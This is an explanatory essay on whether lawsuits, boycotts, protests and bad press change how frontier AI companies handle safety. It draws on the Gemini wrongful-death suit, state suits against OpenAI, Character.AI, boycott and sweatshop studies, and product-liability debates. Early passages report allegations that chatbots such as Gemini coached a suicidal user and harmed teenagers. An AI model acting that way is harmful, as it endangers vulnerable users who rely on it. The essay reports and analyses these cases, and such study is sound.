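# Do public campaigns and lawsuits change how frontier AI companies handle safety?

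## What counts as a change and how to tell what caused it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety practice is what they do to prevent harm from those models, including testing, safeguards, limits on access, disclosure, oversight and occasionally holding back a model. Campaigners, journalists, users, employees, families and state governments press the companies to do more of this, and the companies often announce changes soon afterwards. In public debate about these episodes, people tend to confuse whether the pressure caused the change with how much actually changed.

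Google's chatbot Gemini is a typical case. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025, and in March 2026 his father sued Google over Gemini's part in the death. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* described the suit as apparently the first wrongful-death case over Gemini. About a month later, Google announced new crisis features, according to Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026). When a conversation suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, Gemini would offer one-click access to a crisis hotline, and the offer would stay on screen for the rest of the conversation. Google also said it had trained Gemini not to act as a human-like companion.

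CTV News reported these changes alongside the father's requests to the court, which included orders that Gemini refer suicidal users to crisis services, stop presenting itself as sentient, and end conversations involving self-harm. Google's announcement closely matches the request for referrals and loosely matches the one about sentience. It does not match the request to end conversations, because the hotline button stays visible for the rest of the conversation, which means the conversation continues.

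This looks like a concession, meaning a change in the direction critics asked for. But the order of events is weak evidence that the suit caused it. By early 2026 OpenAI faced several suits over suicides, including the Raine family's, and Character.AI, a company that lets users chat with invented characters, had recently settled one. When suits are that frequent, nearly any safety announcement will follow one.

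### How pressure could reach a decision

Outsiders and staff can put pressure on a company in seven main ways: press exposure, petitions, boycotts, protests, dissent inside the company, private lawsuits and lawsuits by a state. When judging what caused a change, how the pressure reached the decision-makers matters more than which kind it was, because different routes leave different evidence.

Boycotts work, if they work, by reducing revenue, and a boycott that few customers join may never show up in a company's accounts. Lawsuits work by imposing legal costs, which include damages, settlements, lawyers' fees and the risk of an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it). On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states (chief legal officers who can sue on the public's behalf) filed separate suits against OpenAI. They want penalties, damages and orders that would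 change how ChatGPT operates, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A month later a coalition of online safety and consumer organisations sued five companies to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). An order to halt development would cost the companies far more than most awards of damages.

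Lawsuits also bring out new information. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony, plaintiffs may learn what executives knew and when. Press reports and user complaints can inform the company itself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vice-president of NEDA, an American eating-disorders charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about the charity's chatbot, and acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and confirming evidence. If managers really did not know about a problem, learning of it could change their minds without any threat.

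Staff dissent puts pressure on companies that depend on scarce researchers, because they have to worry about who will leave and who will refuse to join. Petitions and protests do companies little direct harm, and most likely influence them by making them fear regulation. That fear has some basis, as Pi and colleagues trace the US Take It Down Act to prolonged advocacy by survivors of deepfake harassment and public-interest groups.

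The same researchers analysed 43 disputes over AI systems and found that institutions weigh what they would lose by giving way against what they would lose by resisting, and that this calculation can matter more than how visible the campaign is. In four disputes, including those over the British government's algorithm for school-leaving grades and NEDA's chatbot, the harm was immediate, the blame was clear and a cheap alternative was available. All four ended within the year they began. Adding a hotline button is also a cheap change. The open letter asking for a pause in AI development was highly visible but failed, because the harm was still in the future and the demand went against the commercial direction of the whole industry.

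The 43 cases cannot show how often pressure works, though. Many of them concern public agencies, not companies. The researchers also drew on well-publicised disputes and stopped collecting cases once new ones added no new categories. That is a sensible way to find patterns, but it gives a poor estimate of the success rate.

### Five levels of change

"Google changed Gemini" could mean several things, and they need different evidence.

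| Level | What it would mean for Gemini | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Google says it will improve crisis support | The blog post |
| Written rule | A company policy states how Gemini must respond to suicidal users | The text of the policy, with its date |
| Working product change | The hotline offer appears when it should | Outsiders try the same prompts before and after |
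| Measured fall in harm | Fewer users come to harm after such conversations | Rates of harm per user, ideally from someone other than Google |
| Lasting change | The feature survives new models, redesigns and the end of the lawsuit | The same tests a year or more later |

A company that stops at the top row has given an announcement-only response, meaning it has promised a change but has not altered its product or conduct. A company can also reach a lower row by adopting a formal policy and then fail to follow it, which sociologists call decoupling.

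Even a court order may not bring about the change it requires. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a dispute that Pi and colleagues studied, plaintiffs challenged the formula Idaho used to set Medicaid budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs switched to arguing that they had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement. In 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, Idaho had still not fully implemented it. The researchers conclude that clear blame for the harm matters most early in a dispute, and that the power to enforce a victory matters most afterward.

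A measured fall in harm is the hardest level of change to establish. The company holds most of the relevant data, and a drop in reported incidents may only mean that vulnerable users have moved to another chatbot. Lawsuit counts can't substitute for this data because lawsuits lag behind the harm. *Emma v. Google* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at EdTech Law Center, describes a suit they filed seven months after the Gemini update over a 13-year-old's heavy use that began four months before the update.

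The levels need not come in order. Engineers can fix a product without telling anyone, and a feature can work exactly as described without saving anyone. Changes at different levels can also have different causes. A company might build a feature for its own reasons, then rush the announcement because of a lawsuit. The lawsuit would then have caused the announcement but not the feature. Much of the disagreement about whether pressure works probably arises because one side is talking about announcements and the other about products.

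### The rival explanations

Saying that a lawsuit caused a change means that the company would not have made it if nobody had sued. Nobody can observe what the company would have done, so the next best approach is to list what else could have produced the change. With AI companies, the same five alternative explanations keep coming up.

The company may have planned the change already. Google described its help feature as "redesigned", so a version of it existed before April, and work on the new one could have started before the complaint. An incident may have prompted the change even without a suit. If Google knew of Gavalas's death before his father sued, it had up to five months to start work before the suit. A law may have required the change. California's Companion Chatbot Law took effect in 2026, and the lawyers in *Emma v. Google* now rely on it. Competitors may have moved first, as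 Character.AI did in October 2025 when it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that this promise immediately raised questions about how the company would verify ages. Some safety features also make business sense, for instance by making a chatbot easier to sell to schools.

New laws and competitors' actions can also explain a company's change, which weakens the claim that a particular lawsuit caused it. But these may also result from public or legal pressure. Campaigners lobby for laws, and Character.AI announced its age limit after a growing number of families had sued it. It is quite possible that litigation in general changed Gemini a lot, even if the Gavalas suit on its own had no effect.

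### Process tracing and comparison groups

Process tracing is a method, common in political science, for judging what caused an outcome in a single case. The investigator lists the competing explanations, works out what evidence each should have left, and when, and checks which best fits the record.

Some evidence can rule out an explanation. Parents filed a second suit against Character.AI on 9 December 2024, according to RetailWire's *Character.AI Releases New Safety Features After Facing Second Lawsuit* (2024), and by 12 December the company was announcing new safety features. The News International's *Character.AI introduces safety measures amid teen suicide lawsuits* reported that these included a separate model for users under 18. Three days is too short to build and test a separate model, so the December suit almost certainly did not cause that work, though it may have determined when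 the company announced it. A mother had already sued in October, and her suit remains a possible cause. Methodologists call this a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, although passing does little to prove it.

An internal email ordering the feature because of the complaint would be a "smoking gun". It would nearly settle the matter, but its absence would mean little, since outsiders seldom see internal emails.

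Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue that these labels are unnecessary. In their view, evidence differs only in degree, and researchers should ask how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. For testimony, which is most of what outsiders get from AI companies, they treat the evidence as the fact that a particular source stated X, since the source may have reasons to say X whether or not it is true. When the eight states sued, an OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had already put in place parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. A company in court has a strong reason to present its safeguards as its own initiative, whether or not earlier pressure produced them, so a statement made after the filing is weak evidence of what caused them. The same statement could be strong evidence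 if the company had made it before the filing.

Comparison groups offer another way to estimate what would have happened without a campaign or lawsuit. If companies that nobody sued made the same change in the same months, the suit probably explains little. Pi and colleagues compare two disputes with well-documented harm and active coalitions. A copyright suit against Anthropic ended in compensation and changes to its training-data practice. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, has largely avoided paying its European fines by arguing that it falls outside European jurisdiction. The researchers attribute the different outcomes to whether a forum had the power to enforce its decisions.

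Such comparisons are weaker for frontier AI companies because there are only a handful of them and plaintiffs do not pick defendants at random. Worse, a company that nobody has sued can read the complaint against its rival and change its own product to avoid being sued. Both companies then change, and the difference between them no longer shows the suit's real effect.

### An illustrative example

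The numbers that follow are made up, to show how the reasoning goes. Someone sues an AI company, and a month later the company releases the safety feature that the plaintiff wanted. Call the explanation that the suit caused the release *S*, and the explanation that the company had planned it anyway *P*. Bayes' rule, in the form that Fairfield and Charman use, says how evidence *E* should shift the odds between them:

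$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(P \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(P)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid P)}$$

Suppose we start with even odds, 1 to 1, that the suit caused the release. If the timing is four times as likely if the suit caused the release as it is if the company had planned it anyway, the odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the suit was the cause. Suppose we then learn that the company had written in a blog post before the suit that it was building the feature. If that post is three times as likely if the release was planned anyway, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or about 57%.

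Fairfield and Charman prefer to measure evidence in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so that separate pieces can be added. They suggest 30 decibels for decisive evidence. The timing adds about 6 decibels in favor of the suit, and the blog post subtracts nearly 5. The remainder, a little over 1 decibel, is roughly the smallest difference in belief that anyone can judge reliably, so 57% is hardly distinguishable from not knowing.

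The starting odds matter as well. Fairfield and Charman recommend either starting at even odds, to avoid favouring an explanation in advance, or trying several starting points to see whether the answer holds. Even odds may favour the suit too much. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a review of research from 68 journals between 2000 and 2020, found that most often neither public opinion nor advocacy influenced policy, though companies may well respond differently from governments. On the same evidence, someone who starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the suit ends at 1 to 3, or 25%, while someone who starts at 4 to 1 ends at 84%.

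The factor of four for timing also varies with how often the company releases such features when nobody is suing. Suppose a suit that does cause a release has an 80% chance of doing so within a month. If the company otherwise releases such features about once a year, at random times, the chance of a release in any given month is 8%, so the timing is ten times likelier if the suit caused the release than if it didn't. If the company averages one release a month, the chance is 63% and the ratio drops to about 1.3. A factor of four fits a company that releases such features two or three times a year.

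Evidence can also overlap. RetailWire's article on Character.AI cites Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), so their two reports that the features followed the suit should not count as two pieces of evidence. The blog post in the example could overlap with the timing in a subtler way. If it had promised the feature for that month, the timing would no longer favour the suit, and the factor of four should be removed.

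Political scientists disagree about whether the benefits of such arithmetic outweigh its drawbacks. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) defend it in *Understanding Bayesianism*. Fairfield and Charman concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness, and they see its main use in showing where two people disagree. If one person puts the factor for timing at 10 and another at 1.3, they may mostly disagree about how often the company releases safety features, which they could settle by going through its old announcements.

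## What campaigns and bad press did to earlier companies

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often campaigns change AI companies. But sociologists and economists have studied boycotts, protests and sweatshop campaigns against older companies for decades, and their results give a rough starting point for estimating how likely it is that a campaign changed an AI company.

### Boycotts, protests and share prices

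The usual estimate of how often boycotts succeed comes from Brayden King, who studies social movements at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. King collected 133 boycotts, aimed at 177 companies, that national American newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. About 25% of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). One target was Toyota, which had run an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would raise its spending with minority businesses by 35%, as King recounts in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011).

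One in four is probably too high a success rate for campaigns in general. King's data leave out boycotts that the national papers didn't cover, and most of those presumably failed. The figure also includes any companies that would have changed anyway.

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were much more likely to give in when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and that attention mattered more if the company's reputation had recently fallen. This doesn't quite show that coverage causes concessions, since a serious grievance could both attract reporters and worry managers.

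Lost sales seem to matter less than one would expect. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* reports that King and colleagues found no difference between the purchases of people who believed they had joined a boycott and those of people who did not support it. Investors do react, though, and in King's data share prices fell by about half a percent after a boycott was announced and by a further 0.7% on average for each day of national coverage.

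Researchers have found a similar pattern for protests, using a method called an event study. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then subtract that expected movement from what the shares did around the protest:

$$AR_{jt} = R_{jt} - (a_j + b_j R_{mt})$$

Here $R_{jt}$ is the return on company $j$'s shares on day $t$, $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole market, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ describe how the two moved together over the preceding 239 days. Adding up the abnormal returns $AR_{jt}$ over the days around the protest gives the gain or loss that market movements don't account for. The table gives the average for 342 protests against listed companies, all reported in the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990.

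| Days counted | All 342 protests | The 274 protests with no other major company news |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days before to 5 days after | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 5 days before to 5 days after | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| Day before and day of the protest | −0.27% | −0.30% |

In the top row, the headline figure of 1% shrinks by more than half when protests that coincided with events such as layoffs, lawsuits or earnings announcements are excluded, so other news probably explains much of it. The two-day figure barely changes, which makes 0.3% the safer estimate. For a company worth $100 billion, that is still $300 million, more than many of the changes protesters ask for would cost.

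Neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a detectable difference to the fall in share price, but the subject of the protest did. Shares fell about four percentage points further when the protest concerned labour, and five and a half points further when it concerned consumers, perhaps because investors expected trouble with the workers or customers the company depends on. The labour result is barely statistically significant. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further fall of a tenth of a percentage point.

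A falling share price gives managers a reason to respond, but they can respond without doing what the protesters want.

### Good works and kept promises

A boycotted company can also try to draw attention to its good works. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted the press releases in which boycotted companies advertised activities such as disaster relief, support for the arts and environmental programmes. They compared 221 boycotted companies with 221 others of similar size and reputation that had issued about as many of these releases beforehand. In the six months after a boycott began, the boycotted companies' average rose from 2.4 releases to 3.4, while the comparison group's fell slightly. After adjusting for each company's press releases on other subjects, the increase was a little over 50% relative to the comparison group. Each additional newspaper article about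 a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of good-works releases.

None of the press releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King also found no sign that the companies became more generous. Releases after the boycott were no more likely to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. The boycotts very likely caused the extra publicity, because the matched companies show roughly what would have happened without them. But the publicity was unrelated to the boycotters' demands. An AI company that announces a grant for online safety research a month after a lawsuit may also be seeking publicity without addressing the plaintiffs' demands, so it would be a mistake to count the grant as a concession.

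Companies can also promise what critics asked for and then not do it. In their classic 1977 account of this decoupling, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt policies, committees and reporting procedures partly because outsiders expect them to. These formalities often get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep them on paper and carry on as before. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that a company can also follow a policy without achieving its purpose. Suppose an AI company has a rule that it must test each model for dangerous abilities. If it skips the tests to meet a launch date, it is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. If it runs every test but the tests can't detect the danger, it has followed the rule without making anyone safer. Critics who only check whether a company keeps its promises will miss the second problem.

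Scholars disagree about how much weight to give symbolic steps. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Georgallis, 2021) summarises a debate in which King argued that companies' responses are often symbolic or superficial, and that activist groups struggle to monitor what happens next. Sarah Soule, a sociologist who also studies protest against companies, was more favourable, noting that companies that set up social-responsibility committees or publish social-responsibility reports have been more receptive to activists later on. Even a symbolic commitment may therefore be worth winning if the next campaign can hold the company to it.

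A promise is easier to enforce when it includes a deadline and something to count. Animal-welfare groups campaigning against battery cages therefore pressed food companies to name a year by which they would buy only cage-free eggs. McDonald's promised in 2015 to make the switch in the United States and Canada within ten years, and said in early 2024 that its American restaurants had done so. The groups that track these pledges report that companies have kept most of those already due. That is a much better record than the theory of decoupling would lead us to expect. But a tally of pledges counts a café chain the same as a supermarket giant, and some states, including California, have meanwhile banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so the campaigns don't explain all of the progress.

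### The Indonesian factories

The strongest evidence that a campaign can change what companies do, and not just what they announce, comes from Indonesian factories in the 1990s. Activists had accused Nike and other brands of using sweatshops. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) used Indonesia's manufacturing census to examine what happened to wages.

The campaign coincided with US trade pressure on Indonesia, so the activists' effect on wages was hard to isolate. After American groups complained about workers' rights in 1989 and 1992, the US government threatened to withdraw tariff privileges from Indonesian exports. Indonesia responded by raising its minimum wage, which doubled in real terms. If Harrison and Scorse had only compared wages at Nike's suppliers before and after the campaign, they would have credited the activists with raises caused by the minimum wage law.

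They separated the two by using the fact that the minimum wage applied to all factories, while the activists concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear. They compared wage growth among foreign-owned and exporting factories in those three industries with wage growth among foreign-owned and exporting factories in other industries:

$$\text{effect of campaign} = \Delta w_{\text{targeted}} - \Delta w_{\text{untargeted}}$$

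where $\Delta w$ is the percentage change in unskilled workers' real wages between 1990 and 1996. Whatever raised wages in both groups, such as the new minimum wage or a boom in exports, drops out of the subtraction. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The difference was 10 to 20 percentage points. Doubling the minimum wage raised unskilled workers' real wages by about 25%. At the targeted factories, the higher minimum wage and the campaigns together raised them by as much as 50%.

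The method assumes that without the campaigns, wages in the two groups would have grown at the same rate. That could be wrong because a minimum wage has most effect where pay is lowest, so the law alone might have raised wages faster in clothing and shoe factories than in other exporting industries. Harrison and Scorse therefore accounted for both the minimum wage and the wage that a factory would otherwise have paid. They also sorted factories by what they made and who owned them at the start of the period, so that a factory could not move into the targeted group because it was doing well. Their result held when they adjusted for changes in output, technology and productivity.

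Other errors would make the estimate too low. Managers of an electronics factory might have raised wages to avoid bad press, which would shrink the gap between the groups. Harrison and Scorse point out that if activists helped bring about the American government's pressure, part of the minimum-wage increase was due to them too.

In the 2004 paper, factories targeted by the campaigns were more likely to close, but the surviving ones hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs. The higher minimum wage, by contrast, reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. The published version, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), again found large wage gains and no significant effect on employment, along with lower investment, falling profits and more closures among smaller plants.

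Why did factory owners pay up? Harrison and Scorse start from a standard model of whether an employer will obey a minimum-wage law, and argue that a company facing a negative publicity campaign has a similar choice. The employer ignores the law if

$$(1-\mu)\,[\pi(w) - \pi(M)] > \mu F$$

where $\pi(w)$ is the profit at the wage the employer would like to pay, $\pi(M)$ is the profit at the required wage, $\mu$ is the chance of getting caught and $F$ is the penalty. To take made-up numbers, suppose that low wages are worth $10 million to a company and it has a 20% chance of getting caught. It will pay the higher wage only if the penalty exceeds $40 million. If the chance of getting caught rises to 50%, a penalty of just over $10 million is enough.

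Indonesia's government did not enforce the minimum wage very strictly. In 1999 the average wage of production workers was above the minimum in only about half of all factories. A factory making shoes for Nike had to worry about foreign reporters as well as inspectors, which raised both $\mu$ and $F$. The law and the campaign probably reinforced each other, because the law set a definite wage and the campaign gave some factories a stronger reason to pay it.

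### Facebook, Twitter and YouTube

Social media companies resemble AI companies more than shoe factories do. Like AI companies, they serve very large numbers of people, write their own rules and can change those rules overnight. To test whether bad press makes them change their rules, researchers collected 19,560 articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that 26 British and American news outlets published between 2005 and 2021. Software classified about a third of the articles as negative. The researchers then matched the articles with 252 substantial changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines, half of them Facebook's.

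One study measured bad press by counting negative articles since a platform's last policy change, restarting from zero after each new change. Each additional unit of accumulated negative coverage was associated with a 6% relative increase in the chance of a policy change, so a platform with a 10% chance in a given week would go to 10.6%. If this pattern held at higher levels, the increases would compound, and ten more units would raise the chance by about 79%, because $1.06^{10} \approx 1.79$.

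The link between bad press and policy changes was strongest in the first three months after a platform's previous policy change and disappeared after about 32 weeks. Because these periods are measured from the previous policy change, not from when the bad press began, the pattern has at least two possible explanations. Companies may respond to public anger when it is new and then get used to it. Or a company that rewrote its rules during a scandal could spend the next few months correcting them while the scandal was still in the news, which would produce much the same pattern.

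It is also unclear whether the bad press caused the changes. The researchers checked whether policy changes bring on bad press and found no sign of it, but other causes are harder to rule out. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, and negative coverage rose sharply. Two months later the European Union's data protection law took effect and companies around the world had to rewrite their privacy policies, so some of the changes that followed the scandal would have happened without it.

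The researchers counted policy changes but didn't examine their content. A new ban on threats counted the same as a clause that lets the company collect more data. So the result shows that platforms rewrite their rules more often when the press is bad, but not whether the changes are what critics wanted. Negative articles about a platform's policies had no more effect than negative articles about anything else. If companies were acting on specific criticisms, one would expect the articles about policies to have more effect.

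Surprisingly, platforms made fewer policy changes when there was more news of regulatory action against them. Each unit of this news was linked to a 13% lower chance of a change. Companies may wait to see what a law will require before they change their policies, or their lawyers may advise against edits that look like an admission. The result could also be a statistical artefact. Much of the news about regulators is negative, and the model already accounts for negative coverage, so the 13% applies only to what remains of regulatory news, which is hard to interpret. The researchers also counted news articles, not laws or fines, so their result is weak evidence about the effects of regulation itself.

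Facebook made 126 changes in about fourteen years, or roughly one every six weeks, so a change soon after a bad headline is weak evidence that the headline influenced it.

The communication scholars Mike Ananny and Tarleton Gillespie call scandals like Cambridge Analytica "public shocks", moments when a platform's effect on public life suddenly becomes visible and people demand that its owners answer for it. They argue that platforms tend to respond by making exceptions to their usual rules, and that the cycle then begins again. Facebook's handling of political advertising fits this pattern. Under pressure over misinformation, Facebook promised in October 2020 to stop running political advertisements after polls closed in the American election, then lifted the ban in March 2021.

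Advertisers have won more than that. In 2017 Procter & Gamble and other large companies discovered that their advertisements were appearing beside violent or otherwise objectionable videos, particularly on YouTube, and several stopped advertising for months. Advertising provided more than 85% of social media companies' earnings, according to Hill (2019), in *Empire and the megamachine*. These platforms put more money into moderators and software that removes unsuitable content. Hill compares the boycott with the US Senate's hearings on Russian misinformation that year, and argues that the platforms dealt with the advertisers' complaints efficiently while elected politicians acted more slowly. Because the two kinds of pressure coincided, it is hard to say how much of the new spending was due to the advertisers alone.

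The advertisers who boycotted YouTube wanted to keep their brands away from embarrassing material, which overlaps only partly with protecting the public. The boycott also affected how educational and LGBTQ videos could earn money on the site, which was not a goal of any safety campaign.

In a later boycott, in July 2020, more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest against hate speech on the site. Facebook has millions of advertisers, most of them small, and its revenue for that quarter was still 22% higher than a year before. It announced wider rules against hateful advertisements in late June, when large companies were joining the campaign but the boycott had not yet begun. Any effect the boycott had probably came more from embarrassment than from lost money.

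### How AI companies differ as targets

Nobody has repeated these studies on frontier AI companies, so any conclusions about them are inferred from the older cases. Some of that evidence suggests that AI companies should be easier to influence. Well-regarded companies are more likely to become boycott targets, according to Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Brayden King*, and in King's data boycotts of highly ranked companies drew 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones. An AI company that advertises its caution has a reputation to lose, and its safety failures make better stories for reporters. Complaints about chatbots that harm their users are also consumer complaints, the kind that hurt share prices most.

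But OpenAI and Anthropic grew through private investment, so they had no daily share price for a protest to push down. They also depend more on subscriptions and business customers than on advertisers. Business customers could in principle do what Procter & Gamble did to YouTube, but they would probably ask for what protects them, such as reliable products and less legal risk, and care less about dangers to everyone else.

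Attention may also be scarcer. King has suggested that companies might do better to wait boycotts out now that so many are under way, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. AI companies face a new controversy almost every week, so they get a lot of bad press but perhaps little sustained attention to any one demand.

The larger difference is that outsiders can check less of what AI companies do. Wages appear in a census, and a buyer can count cage-free eggs. Outsiders can test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, but they can't easily tell whether a company tested an unreleased model properly or what it did with a worrying result. If decoupling depends on outsiders being unable to check, AI companies will probably keep promises about visible product features better than promises about internal testing.

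The cost of giving in also varies much more for AI companies than it did for the shoe factories. Adding a crisis hotline to a chatbot sacrifices very little profit, so in the employer's calculation above, even a modest chance of bad publicity can be enough to justify it. A company that delays a more powerful model could lose its lead over its rivals. Only an enormous expected penalty would outweigh that loss. Bad press and boycotts have rarely led to penalties that large, though courts have sometimes imposed them.

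## When lawsuits make products safer

The economic argument for letting people sue over dangerous products rests on deterrence. Like the Indonesian factory owners who weighed higher wages against likely penalties, a company will add a safeguard if the safeguard costs less than the liability it avoids:

$$C < q \times H$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the safeguard, $H$ is the harm it would prevent, and $q$ is the share of that harm the company expects to pay for.

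Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of harm. It is clearly worth having, but a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm would save just $4 million by adding it, so it does nothing. The company acts if it expects to pay for more than a quarter of the harm, because the safeguard then saves it more than $10 million. If it expects to pay for half, for example, it saves $20 million.

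The real share can be far lower, because many victims never sue and some who sue lose cases they should win. Only about 2% of patients injured by a doctor's negligence bring a claim, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. If 2% of victims sued the company in the example and all won full compensation, spending $10 million would save the company only $800,000.

In theory, courts could make up for victims who don't sue by multiplying the damages paid to those who do. If one victim in 50 collects, that victim would have to receive 50 times the value of the harm. American courts seldom award close to that much, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional.

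Deterrence is also hard to observe. A company that adds a safeguard because it fears a lawsuit may never face one, so a list of famous cases leaves out the times when the threat worked best.

### Documents, settlement terms and insurers

A lawsuit can change a company without a verdict. In discovery, plaintiffs may obtain documents that regulators and reporters have never seen, as they did from the tobacco industry. For about forty years American smokers sued cigarette companies and collected almost nothing, because the companies outspent them and jurors tended to blame smokers for smoking. In the 1990s state governments sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. Minnesota's lawyers forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages, which showed that the companies' own scientists had long known that smoking caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive, while executives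 denied both in public.

Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, and 46 other states signed a joint settlement later that year. The companies agreed to pay those states about $206 billion over 25 years, to give up billboards and cartoon characters, and to put their documents online. Promises about what a company does, such as giving up billboards, are known as conduct terms. The billboards came down, but over the next five years the companies more than doubled their spending on marketing, mostly through discounts on cigarettes. Meta's settlement with US states over harm to children raises the same question of whether a company can honour the terms while pursuing its old aims another way.

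Smoking fell after the tobacco settlement, but it had been falling since the 1960s, and the companies also raised prices to cover the payments. That makes it hard to say how many people quit because of the documents. The documents had a clearer effect on later cases, since the federal government used them to win a racketeering judgment against the companies in 2006.

At an AI company, the equivalent documents would be the results of internal safety tests and the messages about whether to release a model anyway. Plaintiffs get these only if the case reaches discovery, and a company can settle before then or ask the judge to keep the documents confidential. Staff who fear discovery may also write less down. According to Jotwell, many experts believe that malpractice suits similarly make doctors less willing to disclose their mistakes.

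After a run of lawsuits, insurers can add to the pressure for safer products by charging more, insisting on precautions or refusing coverage. But insurance can also weaken deterrence. American doctors' premiums usually don't depend on their own claims records, so a careless doctor seldom pays more for insurance than a careful one.

### Does liability add anything?

Customers and regulators also punish companies for unsafe products, so liability helps only as far as it adds to that pressure. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that for many widely sold products, liability adds too little to justify its cost.

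Liability sometimes makes products safer. A shield on a lawnmower might stop the blades from throwing stones, but if customers don't see the point of it and regulators don't require it, fear of a lawsuit may be the manufacturer's only reason to fit one. When a popular car or drug hurts people, though, reporters notice, customers go elsewhere and regulators step in. Lawsuits then add legal costs of more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

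Polinsky and Shavell draw their evidence from products whose makers were suddenly sued much more often. Suits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine did not change. For cars, they rely on the policy scholar John Graham, who studied five safety problems, including the fuel tanks that exploded in the Ford Pinto. Graham concluded that other pressures would eventually have produced all of the improvements without liability.

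Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, read the same car study differently. Graham also found that liability had contributed to most of the improvements and had sometimes sped them up. Earlier improvements can save many lives. Goldberg and Zipursky point out that defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them.

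Goldberg and Zipursky also object that Polinsky and Shavell demand strong statistical proof that liability makes products safer, but don't demand the same for markets or regulation. They argue that the three are hard to separate, because a lawsuit may uncover facts that reporters publish and regulators then act on. Polinsky and Shavell mention this possibility too, but give it much less weight. Goldberg and Zipursky add that vaccines are an odd test, since biology and regulation leave their makers few alternative designs. They also argue on moral grounds that someone wrongfully injured by a company should be able to hold it to account, whether or not this deters anyone.

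The studies are too few and too crude to settle whether the threat of lawsuits makes products safer. Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to add little where markets and regulators are both strong, but their argument is weaker for chatbots than for cars, because no American agency certifies a chatbot before release as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft. The vaccine example is more worrying. A lawsuit can push a company to adopt a safeguard that exists, such as a crisis hotline, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a powerful model will behave safely. There, liability can at most encourage research or make a company hold a model back.

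### Aircraft, medical devices and hospitals

Small aircraft are the clearest case of liability making a product less safe. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Manufacturers raised their prices, and sales of new planes fell by 90%, according to *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008). Pilots kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

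In 1994 Congress exempted manufacturers from claims over small planes once the planes were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to study how owners and pilots responded. Manufacturers can't redesign planes they have already sold, so any change in accidents at that age should come from the people who fly and maintain them. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% once the exemption applied (Tabarrok, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Marginal Revolution, 2013). Apparently people had taken less care when they or their families could sue the manufacturer. The study doesn't show whether liability made new planes safer.

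AI companies can avoid part of the aircraft problem because they can update a chatbot for all its users at once. Models that people download and run themselves are more like old planes, since the developer can't recall them.

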